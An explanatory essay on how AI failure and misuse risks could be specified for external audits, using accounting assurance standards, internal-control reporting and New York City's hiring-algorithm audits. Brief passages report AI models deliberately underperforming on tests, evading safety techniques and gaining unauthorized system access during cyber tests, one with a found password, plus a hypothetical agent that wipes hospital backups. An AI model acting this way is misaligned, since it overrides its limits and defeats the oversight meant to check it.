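# Specifying AI model failure and misuse risks for external audit reporting

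## What an auditor needs before reporting on a risk

In an external audit, an independent party examines an organization's work or claims and writes a report or opinion for others. The best-known audits concern company accounts, but accountants also report on computer security, compliance with laws and environmental claims. Of the S&P 500 companies that published sustainability information in 2023, 73% had an outside party check at least part of it, according to Center for Audit Quality figures in Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. Researchers and governments have proposed similar audits for companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI).

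Model failure is actual or potential harm from an AI system behaving in ways its developer or user did not intend, including acting outside their control. Misuse is actual or potential harm from a person deliberately using an AI system for a harmful purpose. An auditor can report on either type of risk only after someone has specified what counts as an instance, how to measure it and what evidence would settle a dispute.

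Accounting standards supply most of the criteria an auditor needs for company accounts, but AI has little that is comparable. Sibayan (2025), in *CPA Canada, AICPA Report Highlights Importance of Closing the AI Trust Gap*, described a report in which the Canadian and American institutes of accountants defined assurance over AI systems and looked for opportunities for their members. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the two institutes named the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles.

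### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call this general kind of work an assurance engagement. The main international standard is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which covers assurance on anything other than past financial information.

Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined; for an AI risk, this would usually be the developer. The auditor, whom the IAASB calls the practitioner, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users are those who will rely on the report, such as customers, insurers or a regulator. The conclusion has to raise the confidence of someone other than the responsible party, so a test is not assurance if the developer commissions it and keeps the results private, even if the testers are highly skilled.

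The subject matter is what the auditor examines, and the criteria are the benchmarks for judging it. Applying the criteria to the subject matter produces a claim, for example that a company's internal controls (the procedures and checks it uses to limit a risk) worked effectively over a given year. In an attestation engagement, the company or another party applies the criteria and the auditor checks the result, while in a direct engagement the auditor applies them. For example, a developer might publish the share of harmful requests that its model refuses and have an auditor check the figure (attestation), or it might let the auditor run the test (direct).

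In the first arrangement, the developer must form its own view of a risk before an auditor has anything to attest to. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of US listed companies, and its *Attest Engagements* requires the responsible party, here the developer, to accept responsibility for its claim and not to base it solely on the auditor's procedures.

An auditor needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. This evidence is ordinarily "persuasive rather than conclusive", in the IAASB's words, and auditors can expect less objective evidence about the future than about the past. The auditor states the conclusion in a written report.

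Before accepting an engagement, auditors must check that the subject matter can be measured consistently, the criteria are suitable, and the evidence is likely to be obtainable. If any of these conditions isn't met, the auditor asks for changes and declines the work if they aren't made. If a law requires the engagement anyway, the auditor may not describe it as following the international standard. The same applies when a client restricts the work so tightly that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion. This last rule is relevant to AI developers because they hold nearly all the relevant evidence and decide who sees it.

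### Suitable criteria

The IAASB gives five tests for criteria, and each one excludes something that a developer might plausibly offer.

Relevant criteria produce information that helps users make decisions. A count of safety staff is not relevant if users want to know whether criminals can get past a model's safeguards. Complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably change users' decisions. If a model answers in fifty languages, a refusal rate that the developer measured only in English is incomplete. Reliable criteria allow different auditors to reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. "The model is acceptably safe" is too vague for this, and the IAASB specifically rejects vague descriptions of expectations. Neutral criteria are free from bias, so a set of test questions is not neutral if the developer chose it after seeing which ones its model passed. Criteria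 are not understandable if they rely on a score that only the engineers who invented it can interpret.

The PCAOB has four tests for criteria: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. Objectivity corresponds to the IAASB's neutrality, and measurability to its reliability. Relevance differs slightly, since the PCAOB asks whether criteria are relevant to the subject matter and the IAASB asks whether they help the users. For example, a benchmark score can be relevant to a model without helping an insurer. The PCAOB has no separate test of understandability, but if outsiders would probably misread the criteria, the auditor has to restrict the report to parties who can understand them.

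The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2026) issues attestation standards for engagements outside the PCAOB's remit. Their core sections derive from ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy. In February and March 2026, the AICPA proposed revisions that would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029. The two new subject-specific sections cover sustainability, not AI.

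How closely an auditor must examine criteria depends on where they come from. The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable if a law prescribes them, or if a recognised expert body issued them after an open process and they meet the users' needs. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) are of this kind, and many technology companies use them to obtain reports on their security controls. A company may also write its own criteria, which the auditor must then check against each of the tests. The criteria fail if the resulting report would mislead its readers.

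Users also need to be able to see the criteria, which is especially difficult for dangerous capabilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the leading developers, that companies already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Publishing the pass mark for a test of these capabilities could itself be hazardous. The IAASB allows criteria that only the intended users can see, provided that the report alerts readers to this, but an opinion based on secret benchmarks gives the general public little information.

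Of these requirements, consistency best separates a risk that an auditor can report on from one that is merely worrying. In practice, it means that two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same finding. The PCAOB tells auditors to refuse the work unless competent people using the same criterion would ordinarily obtain "materially similar measurements". ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, likewise explains reliability in terms of what similarly qualified practitioners would find.

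The PCAOB accepts that auditors applying this two-auditor test will sometimes differ because the work takes judgment, and that reasonable estimates of a forecast will vary more than calculations from hard data. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a measure is good, since two auditors could agree exactly on a refusal rate that has no bearing on real attacks. Relevance and completeness therefore remain separate requirements.

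### Materiality and the strength of a conclusion

Auditors look only for material errors and omissions, meaning those that could reasonably sway a decision users make based on the information. (A "material weakness" is a narrower term for a serious fault in a company's controls over its financial reporting.) Materiality depends on what users need, so the IAASB does not vary it with the amount of work the auditor does. Small errors can be material when added together.

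Financial auditors can use money as a common unit for judging materiality, but AI test results have no such unit. A safeguard that fails on one request in a thousand is trivial if the request is for a rude poem, but the same failure rate may be material if the request is for working attack software, since a patient attacker can ask a thousand times. The IAASB's example of a hard case is a company that complied with nine provisions of a law and broke a tenth. The auditor has to weigh how much the tenth provision matters, and would have to do the same for a developer that followed nine steps of its release procedure but skipped the test for dangerous capabilities.

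Auditors report conclusions at two standard levels, reasonable assurance and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the auditor makes the chance of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and then gives an opinion on whether the claim is right in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater chance of being wrong, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material error. American accountants call the first kind of work an examination and the second a review. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples, exercise judgment and rely on controls that can fail. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for AI audits, the AI Assurance Levels.

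Readers can easily mistake the weaker conclusion for the stronger one. In its comments on the AICPA's proposals, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) objected to a sustainability review standard with requirements close to those of an examination, because users might believe they were getting more assurance than other reviews provide. The GAO argued that if a review is not enough, the right response is an examination.

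A developer whose risk is defined too vaguely for reasonable assurance cannot seek limited assurance, the weaker kind, instead. Both the IAASB and the PCAOB hold that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. An auditor also may not use a shortage of evidence as a reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance.

### Audits, model evaluations and consulting

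Most outside scrutiny of AI models so far has consisted of testing, and the vocabulary is unsettled. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a model or company. An audit, which may involve both, is a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance that information is accurate or that a company meets a standard.

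A model evaluation can give an auditor evidence, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone what score would have been good enough. The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reserves "audit" for independent evaluations against transparent criteria. It defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. A red team can show that a flaw exists by getting a model to write malicious software, but a failed attempt shows only that this team found nothing in the time it had. How reassuring that result is depends on criteria that someone other than the red team must supply.

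Evaluations can also be too narrow to support the conclusions drawn from them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", such as testing one component and treating the result as a finding about the whole organisation. A released model might pass every test while the company runs a more capable one internally with fewer safeguards. They add that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so an audit statement about an AI system needs to give the system's version and a date.

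Accountants also perform agreed-upon procedures engagements, in which the client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks and the practitioner reports the factual results without drawing a conclusion. Much outside testing of AI models seems closer to this than to an audit.

The purpose of consulting, unlike assurance, is to help the client improve, and the IAASB excludes such work from its assurance standards. For example, the PCAOB says that an accountant hired solely to help a company strengthen its privacy controls should not then issue a report giving assurance that those controls are effective.

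Some AI researchers distinguish audits from assurance differently than accountants do. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe audits as retrospective and rather punitive examinations of outcomes. They reserve "assurance" for constructive work that also examines processes and recommends improvements. They tried their method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Under the accounting standards, an audit can cover processes as well as outcomes, but work done purely to help the client improve counts as consulting. The accountants' usage is more useful for reporting on risk because it separates the person who gives the opinion from the person who helped build the system.

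### Why model failure and misuse are hard to specify

Brundage and colleagues list four categories of risk that audits should cover: intentional misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction. The first two are awkward to turn into criteria, for different reasons.

Whether a model has failed depends on what someone intended. A false medical dosage is clearly a failure, but suppose a user asks a coding assistant to "clean up" a project and it deletes files the user wanted. Whether that is a failure depends on what the user meant, what the developer had told customers to expect, and which of the two takes precedence. Auditors cannot inspect intentions directly, so the developer has to write its intentions down in a specification, a set of instructions or a public commitment before anyone can measure departures from them. Because failures are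 measured against these documents, a developer that promises very little will have few recorded failures.

In cases of misuse, the intent is clear enough in principle, but it is the intent of people outside the company. How much harm a model enables depends on who wants to attack, how skilled they already are, and what they could have done with a search engine. The auditor's client controls none of this and knows only part of it. The model's output may not show whether a request was misuse either, since a security engineer and an attacker can ask for the same code.

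Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser, make model failure and misuse harder to tell apart. Suppose a customer tells an agent to test the security of the customer's own network, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's. This is model failure if the customer wanted only the test, but it looks more like misuse if the customer worded the request in the hope that the agent would go further. The intrusion is the same in both cases, and the logs may be too. If the definition depends on motive, two auditors would end up arguing about what the customer intended. They could more easily agree on whether the agent entered a system that its written instructions did not name, and decide later whether to classify the incident as failure or misuse.

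### Five kinds of statement

Under the PCAOB's rules, the subject matter of an engagement can include past events, measured or forecast performance, systems and processes, and behaviour such as compliance with a law. For AI risks, it helps to distinguish statements about events, capabilities, controls, compliance with stated procedures, and levels of risk.

No auditor could report on the sentence "our model could help someone carry out a cyberattack" as it stands. It gives no probability for "could" and no threshold for "help". "Someone" might be a teenager or an intelligence service, and "cyberattack" covers anything from a stolen password to a power cut. The table rewrites the sentence in five ways, using invented figures.

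| Kind of statement | The claim restated | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Event | In the first half of 2026 our abuse team confirmed 14 cases in which a customer used the model to break into a computer system. | Case files, account logs, the written rule for confirming a case, reports from victims |
| Capability | With safeguards off, version 4 broke into at least six of ten machines on a named test network, with no human help and one 24-hour attempt at each. | The test network, full transcripts, proof of the model version, the scoring rules, a repeat run |
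| Control | From January to June our filter blocked at least 95% of a fixed set of requests for attack help, and staff reviewed every flagged account within a day. | The filter's design, test results from across the period, a sample of flagged accounts with times of review, records of changes |
| Compliance | Before releasing version 4 we ran every cyber test listed in our published policy, and the safety officer signed the results. | The policy in force on that date, dated test records, the signature, the release log |
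| Level of risk | Over the next year the model will add less than one percentage point to the chance of a cyberattack costing over $100 million. | Estimates of who might attack, what they could do without the model, how often safeguards fail, and what attacks cost |

Two auditors would probably agree on the event if the rule for confirming a case is clear. But the event covers only confirmed cases. The company's files don't include break-ins that nobody traced to the model, so an auditor could support a claim about how many cases the company found but could say much less about how many occurred.

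The capability claim passes the test because it specifies the model version, the machines and the number of attempts. Results still vary from run to run, so the two auditors need an agreed margin. A demonstration can establish the claim because it is about what the model can do. To show that the model cannot break into more than six machines, auditors would have to rule out every better way of prompting and equipping it. Brundage and colleagues also warn that more capable systems may deliberately perform below their ability in tests.

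Under the AICPA's trust services criteria, a "type 1" report covers whether controls are suitably designed. A "type 2" report adds an opinion on whether they worked over a period, and describes the tests. The claim about the filter needs a type 2 report. It must also state its number, because established control criteria do not always include one. The AICPA notes, for example, that its availability objective sets no minimum level of performance. The IAASB suggests that the auditor may need to do more work even when a control passes narrowly, such as when a test finds a 9% error rate and the criteria permit 10%. An opinion on the filter would still cover a fixed set of requests, while attackers keep inventing new ones.

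Compliance with a stated procedure is the easiest of the five to agree on, since the tests either took place before the release or did not. It may also be the least informative, because an auditor can correctly report that a developer complied in full with a policy that demands little.

The statement about a level of risk is the one most readers want, but it is also the hardest to audit. Two auditors could check the arithmetic and confirm that the company followed its own method. They would have far more trouble agreeing on how many capable attackers exist or how much the model adds to what those attackers could already do, and modest differences on each point could move the estimate from well under one percentage point to well over it. A year without a large attack would not show which auditor was right, because such a year is likely under either estimate. The PCAOB tolerates a wider range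 in forecasts, but this helps only if the whole range falls on the same side of the threshold.

A developer in this position can still ask for an opinion on the parts that pass. The IAASB permits an engagement on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. The auditor should also consider whether that aspect meets the users' needs, and whether the developer has left out something more important that looks worse. For example, if the opinion is that a developer ran its cyber tests on time, the report should be worded so that readers do not mistake it for an opinion that the model is unlikely to cause a serious attack.

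## How financial auditors report on risk and internal control

Auditors of company accounts can't rule out that a borrower will default, that the company will lose a lawsuit, or that an employee will find a way around a control. Their reports instead make narrower statements, using terms that professional standards define in advance.

### Material weaknesses

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required American public companies to have internal accounting controls (Center for Audit Quality, 2019). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also required larger listed companies to obtain an auditor's opinion on whether their controls over financial reporting work.

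That opinion depends on whether the auditor finds a material weakness. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* defines this as a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates "a reasonable possibility" that the company's controls will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement in its annual or interim accounts. The PCAOB took the meaning of "reasonable possibility" from the Financial Accounting Standards Board's Statement No. 5, a rule on uncertain losses. It covers events that are "probable" (likely) or "reasonably possible" (the chance is more than slight). An earlier PCAOB standard, quoted in Compliance Week, used the phrase "more than remote likelihood", which sets much the same threshold.

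Auditors do not have to express this possibility as a percentage. They consider how likely the controls are to fail, how large the resulting error could be, and whether another control would catch it. Their assessment does not depend on whether an error has occurred. For example, if one employee can both create new suppliers and approve payments to them, the company may have a material weakness even in a year when that employee stole nothing.

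A single material weakness requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the accounts are correct. Under AS 2201, an auditor who finds no misstatements cannot conclude from this that a control works, and has to test the control directly.

The opinion applies as of a stated date, and auditors must warn in the report that controls may miss misstatements and may become inadequate as conditions change. Auditors do not have to search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, so they must not report that they found none.

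Companies often report material weaknesses late. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct earlier accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses in the period when the accounts were wrong. So a clear definition of a material weakness doesn't guarantee that companies and auditors will find one before it does damage.

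### Critical and key audit matters

An audit opinion on a company's accounts is close to pass or fail, so readers learn little from it about the parts that were hard to check. Regulators responded by requiring auditors to describe those parts. The IAASB introduced "key audit matters" for listed companies in 2015, according to FM magazine's *New IAASB standard changes auditor's reporting model* (2015). US auditors have reported "critical audit matters" since 2019.

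Under the American definition, which the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* repeats from the standard AS 3101, a critical audit matter is one that the auditor raised, or had to raise, with the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the audit. It must relate to accounts or disclosures that are material to the financial statements, and it must have involved "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment". The Center for Audit Quality's *Critical Audit Matters* (2019) points out that not every significant risk qualifies, because some large risks are easy to audit.

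The IAASB's international standard, *ISA 701, Communicating Key Audit Matters in the Independent Auditor's Report*, defines key audit matters as those the auditor judges to have been "of most significance" in the current period's audit, chosen from matters already raised with the people who govern the company. Under both standards, the auditor explains why each matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it, but does not give a separate opinion on it.

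The British version began in 2013, and studies suggest that investors learned little from it. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023), in *Why Are Expanded Audit Reports Not Informative to Investors?*, examined market reactions to the risks that auditors of London-listed companies described. They found no sign that the descriptions gave investors new information, and most of the risks had already appeared in earnings announcements, conference calls or earlier annual reports. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom*, compared companies with premium listings, which had to follow the rule, with companies exempt from it, and also found no significant change in how investors reacted.

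Critics also say the descriptions have become boilerplate, with similar paragraphs on goodwill or revenue recurring each year. Some repetition is reasonable, since a company's hardest estimate may be the same every year. But the average number of critical audit matters per report has been falling, and the PCAOB is researching whether new guidance or a change to the standard would improve this reporting.

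An AI developer's auditor could use the format to explain which test results were hardest to verify. In a financial audit, however, a matter reported this way must relate to a material account or disclosure. The risk that a model could help someone make a weapon does not meet that requirement until it affects the company's finances.

### Going concern

The auditor's most direct statement about the future concerns whether the company will survive. Accounts normally assume that a company is a "going concern", able to keep operating and pay its debts. Under the PCAOB's AS 2415, the auditor evaluates whether there is "substantial doubt" about the company's ability to continue as a going concern for a reasonable period of up to one year from the date of the accounts. Under the IAASB's equivalent, ISA 570, the auditor considers whether a "material uncertainty" exists and looks at least twelve months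 ahead.

The PCAOB states that auditors making this evaluation are not responsible for predicting future events, and that a company's collapse within the year does not in itself show that the auditor did poor work. It also says that readers should not treat a report that mentions no substantial doubt as assurance that the company will survive.

Even this modest statement is possible only because the question is narrow. It covers one outcome over a fixed period, and most of the evidence (cash balances, loan terms, sales forecasts) is in the company's own files. A developer could make a similarly narrow statement, such as whether it has enough trained staff and computing power to keep its misuse monitoring running for the next twelve months. Judging whether criminals will defeat the monitoring in that time depends largely on evidence the developer does not hold.

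### Forecasts and sustainability reports

Auditors also report on forecasts, under separate standards. Under the IAASB's ISAE 3400, the auditor reports whether anything suggests that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast, and gives an opinion on whether the company prepared the forecast properly from those assumptions. The auditor gives no opinion on whether the forecast will come true.

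The newest standard is the IAASB's ISSA 5000 (2024), for assurance on sustainability information. It applies to reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, and allows both limited and reasonable assurance. Its subject is very broad, covering environmental, social, governance and other sustainability-related matters that a law, a reporting framework or the company itself identifies.

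For estimates and forward-looking information, an auditor giving limited assurance evaluates whether the company applied the criteria properly and used a suitable method consistently. Reasonable assurance requires more work, such as testing the company's assumptions and data or producing an independent estimate. If a company says it will halve its emissions by 2035, the auditor can check the starting figure, the planned reductions and the arithmetic, but cannot confirm that emissions will halve.

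ISSA 5000 is the closest of these precedents to AI risk, because it deals with harm to outsiders and quantities that have no natural price. It still relies on criteria from elsewhere, such as carbon accounting's agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, and its published rules for calculating emissions. If a developer asked for assurance on a forecast of misuse, the auditor could follow the same steps but would have no comparable unit or rules.

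### AI in companies' risk disclosures

Most of what listed companies now tell investors about AI risk appears outside the audited accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to describe the material factors that make an investment in them risky. These "risk factors" appear in the annual report (Form 10-K) and in the prospectus for a first sale of shares.

The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI-related risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in filings available by mid-August 2025. Its later report, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, put the share at 83% as of December 2025. These figures depend on a broad definition of AI that includes robotics and automation (CFO Brew, *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks*, 2025).

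*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies of all sizes, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in the 2024 filings. Many of the disclosures were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk. The Autonomy Institute found that 380 of 503 filings by S&P 500 companies had added or expanded AI risk factors in 2025, according to Stanford Law School's *Material by Design*.

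The risks in these filings are mostly risks to the company itself. Carrier Management (2025) reported that reputational harm was the most common in the August 2025 count, at 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. The total does not reflect severity, so a bank worried about an embarrassing chatbot counts the same as a developer worried about biological weapons.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a much more detailed set of risk factors when it filed for an initial public offering (IPO) on October 26, 2026. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

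On model failure, Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that AI systems could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. On misuse, the company states that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards are incomplete and people have already circumvented them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

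An auditor could check only a few of these statements. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that in one case a model used a password it had found to obtain administrator access. An auditor could check these events against logs. The warnings about what AI "could" do may be sincere and useful to investors, but they are too vague to check.

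Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers risks to investors at length but includes little about risks to everyone else. The filing has this focus because a prospectus is meant to inform potential investors. Even a fully audited set of risk factors could therefore leave out harms that the company never has to pay for.

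### What auditors do with this text

The auditor's opinion in an annual report covers the financial statements and their notes. The PCAOB's AS 2710 requires the auditor to read the rest of the annual report, including the risk factors, and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements. The auditor has no duty to test whether this other text is true. If the auditor finds an inconsistency and the company refuses to correct it, the auditor can add an explanation to the audit report, withhold the audit report or resign.

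The regulator does not vouch for the prospectus either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

The SEC can still penalize false statements. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had misled clients about their use of AI (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). In October 2026 the agency's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that it was examining AI companies' disclosures (Prentice, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, 2026).

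The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record that its Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend more specific disclosure rules on AI. The SEC has not adopted them. The rules would require companies to adopt a definition of AI, disclose how their boards oversee it, if they do, and report how they use it and its material effects. The committee found current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent", as quoted by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

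SEC chairman Paul Atkins rejected the proposal the same day, saying that existing rules already require companies to report material information about AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). In a later speech, summarized by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, he argued that disclosure checklists can bury useful information. The proposal would have done little for auditors anyway, because each company could have chosen its own definition of AI and none of the three parts called for an outside check.

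### An AI failure in the accounts

Suppose a software company sells an AI agent that manages hospitals' computer systems. The company's financial year ends on December 31, 2026, and its auditor treats errors above $60 million as material. The table shows how the company would account for one failure under the American rules on uncertain losses. All the figures are invented.

| Date | What the company knows | Effect on the 2026 accounts |
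|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | The agent has deleted files in internal tests, but no customer has lost anything | None, because a general risk of future failures is not a liability |
| November 12 | The agent wipes a hospital group's records and backups; the group has not made a claim | A note, if a claim is probable and a loss is at least reasonably possible |
| December 20 | The group claims $400 million; the company's lawyers think a loss is reasonably possible but not likely | A note with an estimate of the possible loss, or a statement that the company cannot make one |
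| February 10, 2027 | Settlement talks make a loss likely, somewhere between $120 million and $200 million, with no figure more likely than another | A charge of $120 million, the bottom of the range, and a note on the possible further $80 million |

The company issues its accounts later that February. The charge belongs in the 2026 accounts because the agent failed in 2026, even though the evidence about its cost arrived afterwards. If the agent had wiped the records in January 2027 instead, the 2026 accounts would include at most a note, with no charge.

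The auditor would read the claim and the settlement offers, write to the company's lawyers and judge whether $120 million is a reasonable estimate. Because the amount is material and hard to estimate, it might well become a critical audit matter. If the company could not pay, the auditor would also have to consider whether there was substantial doubt about its survival. If the risk factors still described data loss as only a possibility, the auditor would have reason to question the wording.

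The missing safeguard that let the agent delete backups is not in itself a material weakness, however serious the failure was for the hospitals, because the term covers only controls over financial reporting. If the legal department had failed to tell the finance department about the claim, that could be a material weakness, because the accounts might have omitted $120 million. A missing safeguard could also count if the company used the agent to prepare its own accounts, since the agent's errors could misstate them directly.

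Much of the harm would never appear in the company's accounts. Patients whose operations were delayed might not sue, and near misses at other hospitals would cost the company nothing. Misuse can be even less visible. If criminals used the agent to steal from thousands of people and no court held the company responsible, its accounts might show only the subscription fees the criminals had paid.

### What transfers to AI

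The control opinion transfers best to AI audits. A developer could define a serious safeguard weakness as one that leaves a reasonable possibility that a user will obtain working attack software from a released model without staff detecting it within a day. An auditor could then test the filter and the monitoring, and report a weakness before anyone exploited it. Illinois's AI audit law already includes an assessment of internal controls. The PCAOB's approach also shows that a severity test can work without a numerical probability if the definition specifies the bad outcome and how likely is too likely.

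AI harms have no common unit like money, so the developer would still have to set a separate materiality threshold for each type of harm.

Accountants also share a long record of how to apply their terms. The rule that defines "reasonably possible" dates from 1975, and auditors, regulators and courts have argued over it since. Detailed accounting rules determine what the correct figure is, so an auditor can recognize a misstatement. Auditors of AI models could adopt the phrase "reasonable possibility", but without comparable cases and rules, two of them could easily apply it differently to the same filter.

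## New York City's hiring-algorithm audits and their single measure

New York City left its auditors much less room to disagree, because its rules specify the exact calculation. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

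### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) applies to programs that use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, later narrowed the law's scope in its rules. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

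The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data and, for each category, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

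### The calculation

For a tool that selects candidates or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each category of people. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate instead. Either rate then produces an impact ratio:

Selection rate = people in the category who move forward ÷ people in the category who applied

Scoring rate = people in the category who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the category

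Impact ratio = rate for the category ÷ rate for the category with the highest rate

The auditor calculates the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which the rules call intersectional categories. The data must normally come from real use of the tool. If there is too little of this data for a statistically significant audit, the employer may use test data but must explain where it came from.

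Suppose 1,070 people apply for a job and a tool chooses whom to interview. Sixty of them do not state their sex or race, so the auditor reports that number and leaves them out of the calculations. The table shows the other 1,010. The figures are invented, and a real audit would use seven racial and ethnic categories instead of three.

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio, small groups excluded | Impact ratio, small groups included |
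|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| White women | 300 | 144 | 48.0% | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Black men | 200 | 96 | 48.0% | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Black women | 200 | 76 | 38.0% | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Native American men | 6 | 4 | 66.7% | – | 1.00 |
| Native American women | 4 | 0 | 0.0% | – | 0.00 |

The tool selected 49.4% of all men and 43.7% of all women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.88. It selected 49% of White applicants and 43% of Black applicants, which also gives a ratio of 0.88. Only the intersectional figures show that the tool selected Black women at a much lower rate than any of the other larger groups.

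The last two columns differ because the auditor may exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The six Native American men have the highest selection rate, so including them lowers every other category's ratio by a quarter. Two competent auditors could therefore publish quite different ratios from the same data. Readers could still reconcile the ratios, since an auditor who excludes a category must give a reason and publish the category's size and selection rate.

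The scoring rate has a different weakness, since it doesn't measure how far above the median candidates score. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but men have all of the top fifty scores. The impact ratio is 1.00 for both sexes, yet an employer that interviews only the top fifty will interview no women.

### No pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants further investigation. The ratio of 0.76 for Black women in the table would fall below that threshold. But the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores candidates for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian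 women.

The auditor reports how often a tool has selected people from each group, and does not have to conclude whether the tool is fair. Because the checks are fixed, the work is closer to an agreed-upon procedures engagement than to assurance.

### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may differ for other kinds of work.

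These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use a covered tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have kept its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell whether the others are violating the law. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

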